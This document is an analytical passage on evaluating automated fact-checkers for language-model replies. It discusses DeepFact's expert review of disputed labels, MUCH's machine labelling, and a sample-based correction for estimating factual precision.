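In *DeepFact*, Huang and colleagues found signs that errors in older human labels lower checkers' measured accuracy. Their checking agent disagreed with 90 of 200 labels in ExpertQA, a collection of model replies labelled by experts. Other experts then judged 30 of the disputed claims without seeing the label or the agent's verdict, and agreed with the agent on 28. These experts could use language models, which may have made the same mistakes as the agent. Reviewing only disputed claims also can't lower a checker's score, because it misses cases where the checker and the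 label are both wrong.

### Having experts review the disputes

As a remedy, Huang and colleagues propose using checkers to challenge the human labels in their own benchmark. Experts first label every claim. When a checker's verdict differs from the label, the checker must supply reasons and evidence, and an expert decides whether these are stronger than the reasons for the existing label. The researchers then score the checker against the revised labels.

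They tested this with the doctoral students who, working alone, had given the right verdict on only 60.8% of the hidden known-answer checks. The students reviewed the verdicts of three increasingly capable agents, without being told how reliable each agent was. Their accuracy on the same checks rose to 80.4% with the first agent, 85.3% with the second and 90.9% with the third.

An agent corrected the expert in 22.4% of the study's 143 checks and misled the expert in 2.8%. These shares match the first round of review, and the table converts them to numbers of claims.

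| Expert alone | Agent | Claims | Expert right after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

The students accepted the agent's verdict in 32 of the 40 cases where it was right and they were wrong, but in only 4 of the 23 cases where they were right and it was wrong, so they weren't simply deferring to it. Together they were right on 115 claims, more than the students (87) or the agent (104) alone. But the review corrected none of the 16 claims that both had got wrong. If the expert and the agent make the same mistake, there is no dispute to review, so only a different checker can find it.

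#### Does the mix of checks flatter the gain?

Of the 143 checks, 120 contained planted errors, so rejecting every claim would have scored 84%. After the first round of review, the students still scored below that. An agent that made them more suspicious of every claim would also have raised their score, even if it hadn't helped them tell true sentences from false ones.

This can explain only part of the gain. Working alone, the students gave 87 right verdicts, so they caught at most 87 of the planted errors. At the end they gave 130 right verdicts, and since only 23 of the checks were true, they caught at least 107 errors. They clearly got better at catching errors.

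The effect on the true sentences is less clear. The 13 verdicts still wrong at the end could all have come from missing planted errors, or all from rejecting true sentences. The table shows what these extremes would mean for ordinary sentences, of which 27% are unsupported. It assumes the students had accepted all 23 true sentences when working alone.

| | True sentences accepted | Planted errors caught | Accuracy on ordinary sentences |
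|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 23 of 23 | 64 of 120 | 87% |
| After review, all 13 mistakes on planted errors | 23 of 23 | 107 of 120 | 97% |
| After review, all 13 mistakes on true sentences | 10 of 23 | 120 of 120 | 59% |

The case in the last row is unlikely, because DeepFact-Eval, which supplied the verdicts in the last two rounds, accepts most supported sentences. But a rise from 60.8% to 90.9% on these checks doesn't mean the labels on ordinary claims improved by 30 points. Some of the gain may also have come from the students looking at the same claims again.

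The review creates its own circularity because DeepFact-Eval's accuracy of 83.4% is measured against labels that experts had revised after reading its arguments. Experts did not reconsider labels in response to SAFE or the other older checkers, which gives DeepFact-Eval an advantage of unknown size. The known-answer checks are better evidence because their correct verdicts were fixed in advance. Huang and colleagues report that no competing checker beat their agent on those checks.

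Reviewing disputes takes experts much less time than labelling everything again. The number of claims experts had to check fell from 621 in the first round to 361, 247 and 182 in the three rounds of review, which together took about a third of the experts' time. The researchers also recalculated the results as if experts had reviewed only some of the disputes. Reviewing a random three-quarters of them in each round would have given a final accuracy of 89.5% instead of 90.9%, and reviewing a quarter would have given 76.2%.

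### A few human verdicts and many machine ones

*MUCH* used machine verdicts for nearly all its labels and people only to check a sample. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 each labelled about 34,100 claims, using passages from a Wikipedia page known to contain the answer to the question. This cost about $50, or 0.15 cents per claim for both verdicts. People would have needed about 100 hours. *MUCH* kept only the replies on which the two models agreed about every claim. Two people then labelled 865 claims from 200 of these replies, and disagreed with the models about as much as with each other.

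This is very cheap, but the filter discards any reply with a disputed claim, and long replies are more likely to contain one. Judging by the totals, the discarded replies had about 8.5 claims on average, compared with 4.3 for those that remained. The filter also removes the claims that are hardest to judge, so the good agreement with people applies only to the easier ones. Both models come from OpenAI, so they may well share mistakes.

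Researchers who want to estimate a model's factual precision don't need to discard anything. They can have a program check every claim, have people check a random sample, and use the sample to correct the program's result:

corrected precision = program's precision on all claims + (people's precision on the sample − program's precision on the sample)

Suppose a program labels 76% of 20,000 claims as supported. On a random sample of 500 of those claims, the program labels 78% as supported and people label 81%. Adding the 3-point difference to the program's 76% gives a corrected precision of 79%.

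How much this helps depends on how often the program and the people agree on individual claims. The table shows how many human verdicts alone would give the same precision as 500 human verdicts combined with a very large number of machine verdicts. It assumes that about 80% of the claims are supported, the claims are independent, and the program's two kinds of mistakes are equally common.

| Agreement on single claims | Human verdicts needed without the program |
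|---|---|
| 97% | About 2,700 |
| 90% | 800 |
| 84% | 500 |
| 75% | 320 |

At BAFE's level of agreement, the program saves a bit more than a third of the human work. At SAFE's level it saves almost nothing, and below that the simple correction adds more noise than it removes. Machine verdicts cost almost nothing compared with human ones, but they can replace many human verdicts only if the program is right about individual claims, and a program can have a good average while getting individual claims wrong.

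The sample also has to come from the model being tested. The LLaMA version of Min and colleagues' checker was off by 0.4 points for ChatGPT and 9.9 points for PerplexityAI, so a correction based on one would not have worked for the other. Each new model therefore needs some new human verdicts, though far fewer than checking all its claims would take.

Huang and colleagues plan to divide the work of updating their benchmark in a similar way, leaving most reviews to agents and calling in experts once the accumulated changes exceed 5% of the verdicts. They base this plan on tests in which an agent that reviewed the disputes between two sets of machine verdicts did better on the known-answer checks than the agent whose verdicts it reviewed.

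In both designs, the result depends on a few human verdicts, so any mistakes in them carry over into the correction. If annotators miss half of the unsupported claims in the sample, the corrected precision will be too high no matter how many claims the program checks. But with only 500 claims to label, researchers can afford to spend more on each. Three annotators cost $7.50 per claim in the Japanese study. At that rate, labeling the sample would cost $3,750, compared with $150,000 for all 20,000 claims.
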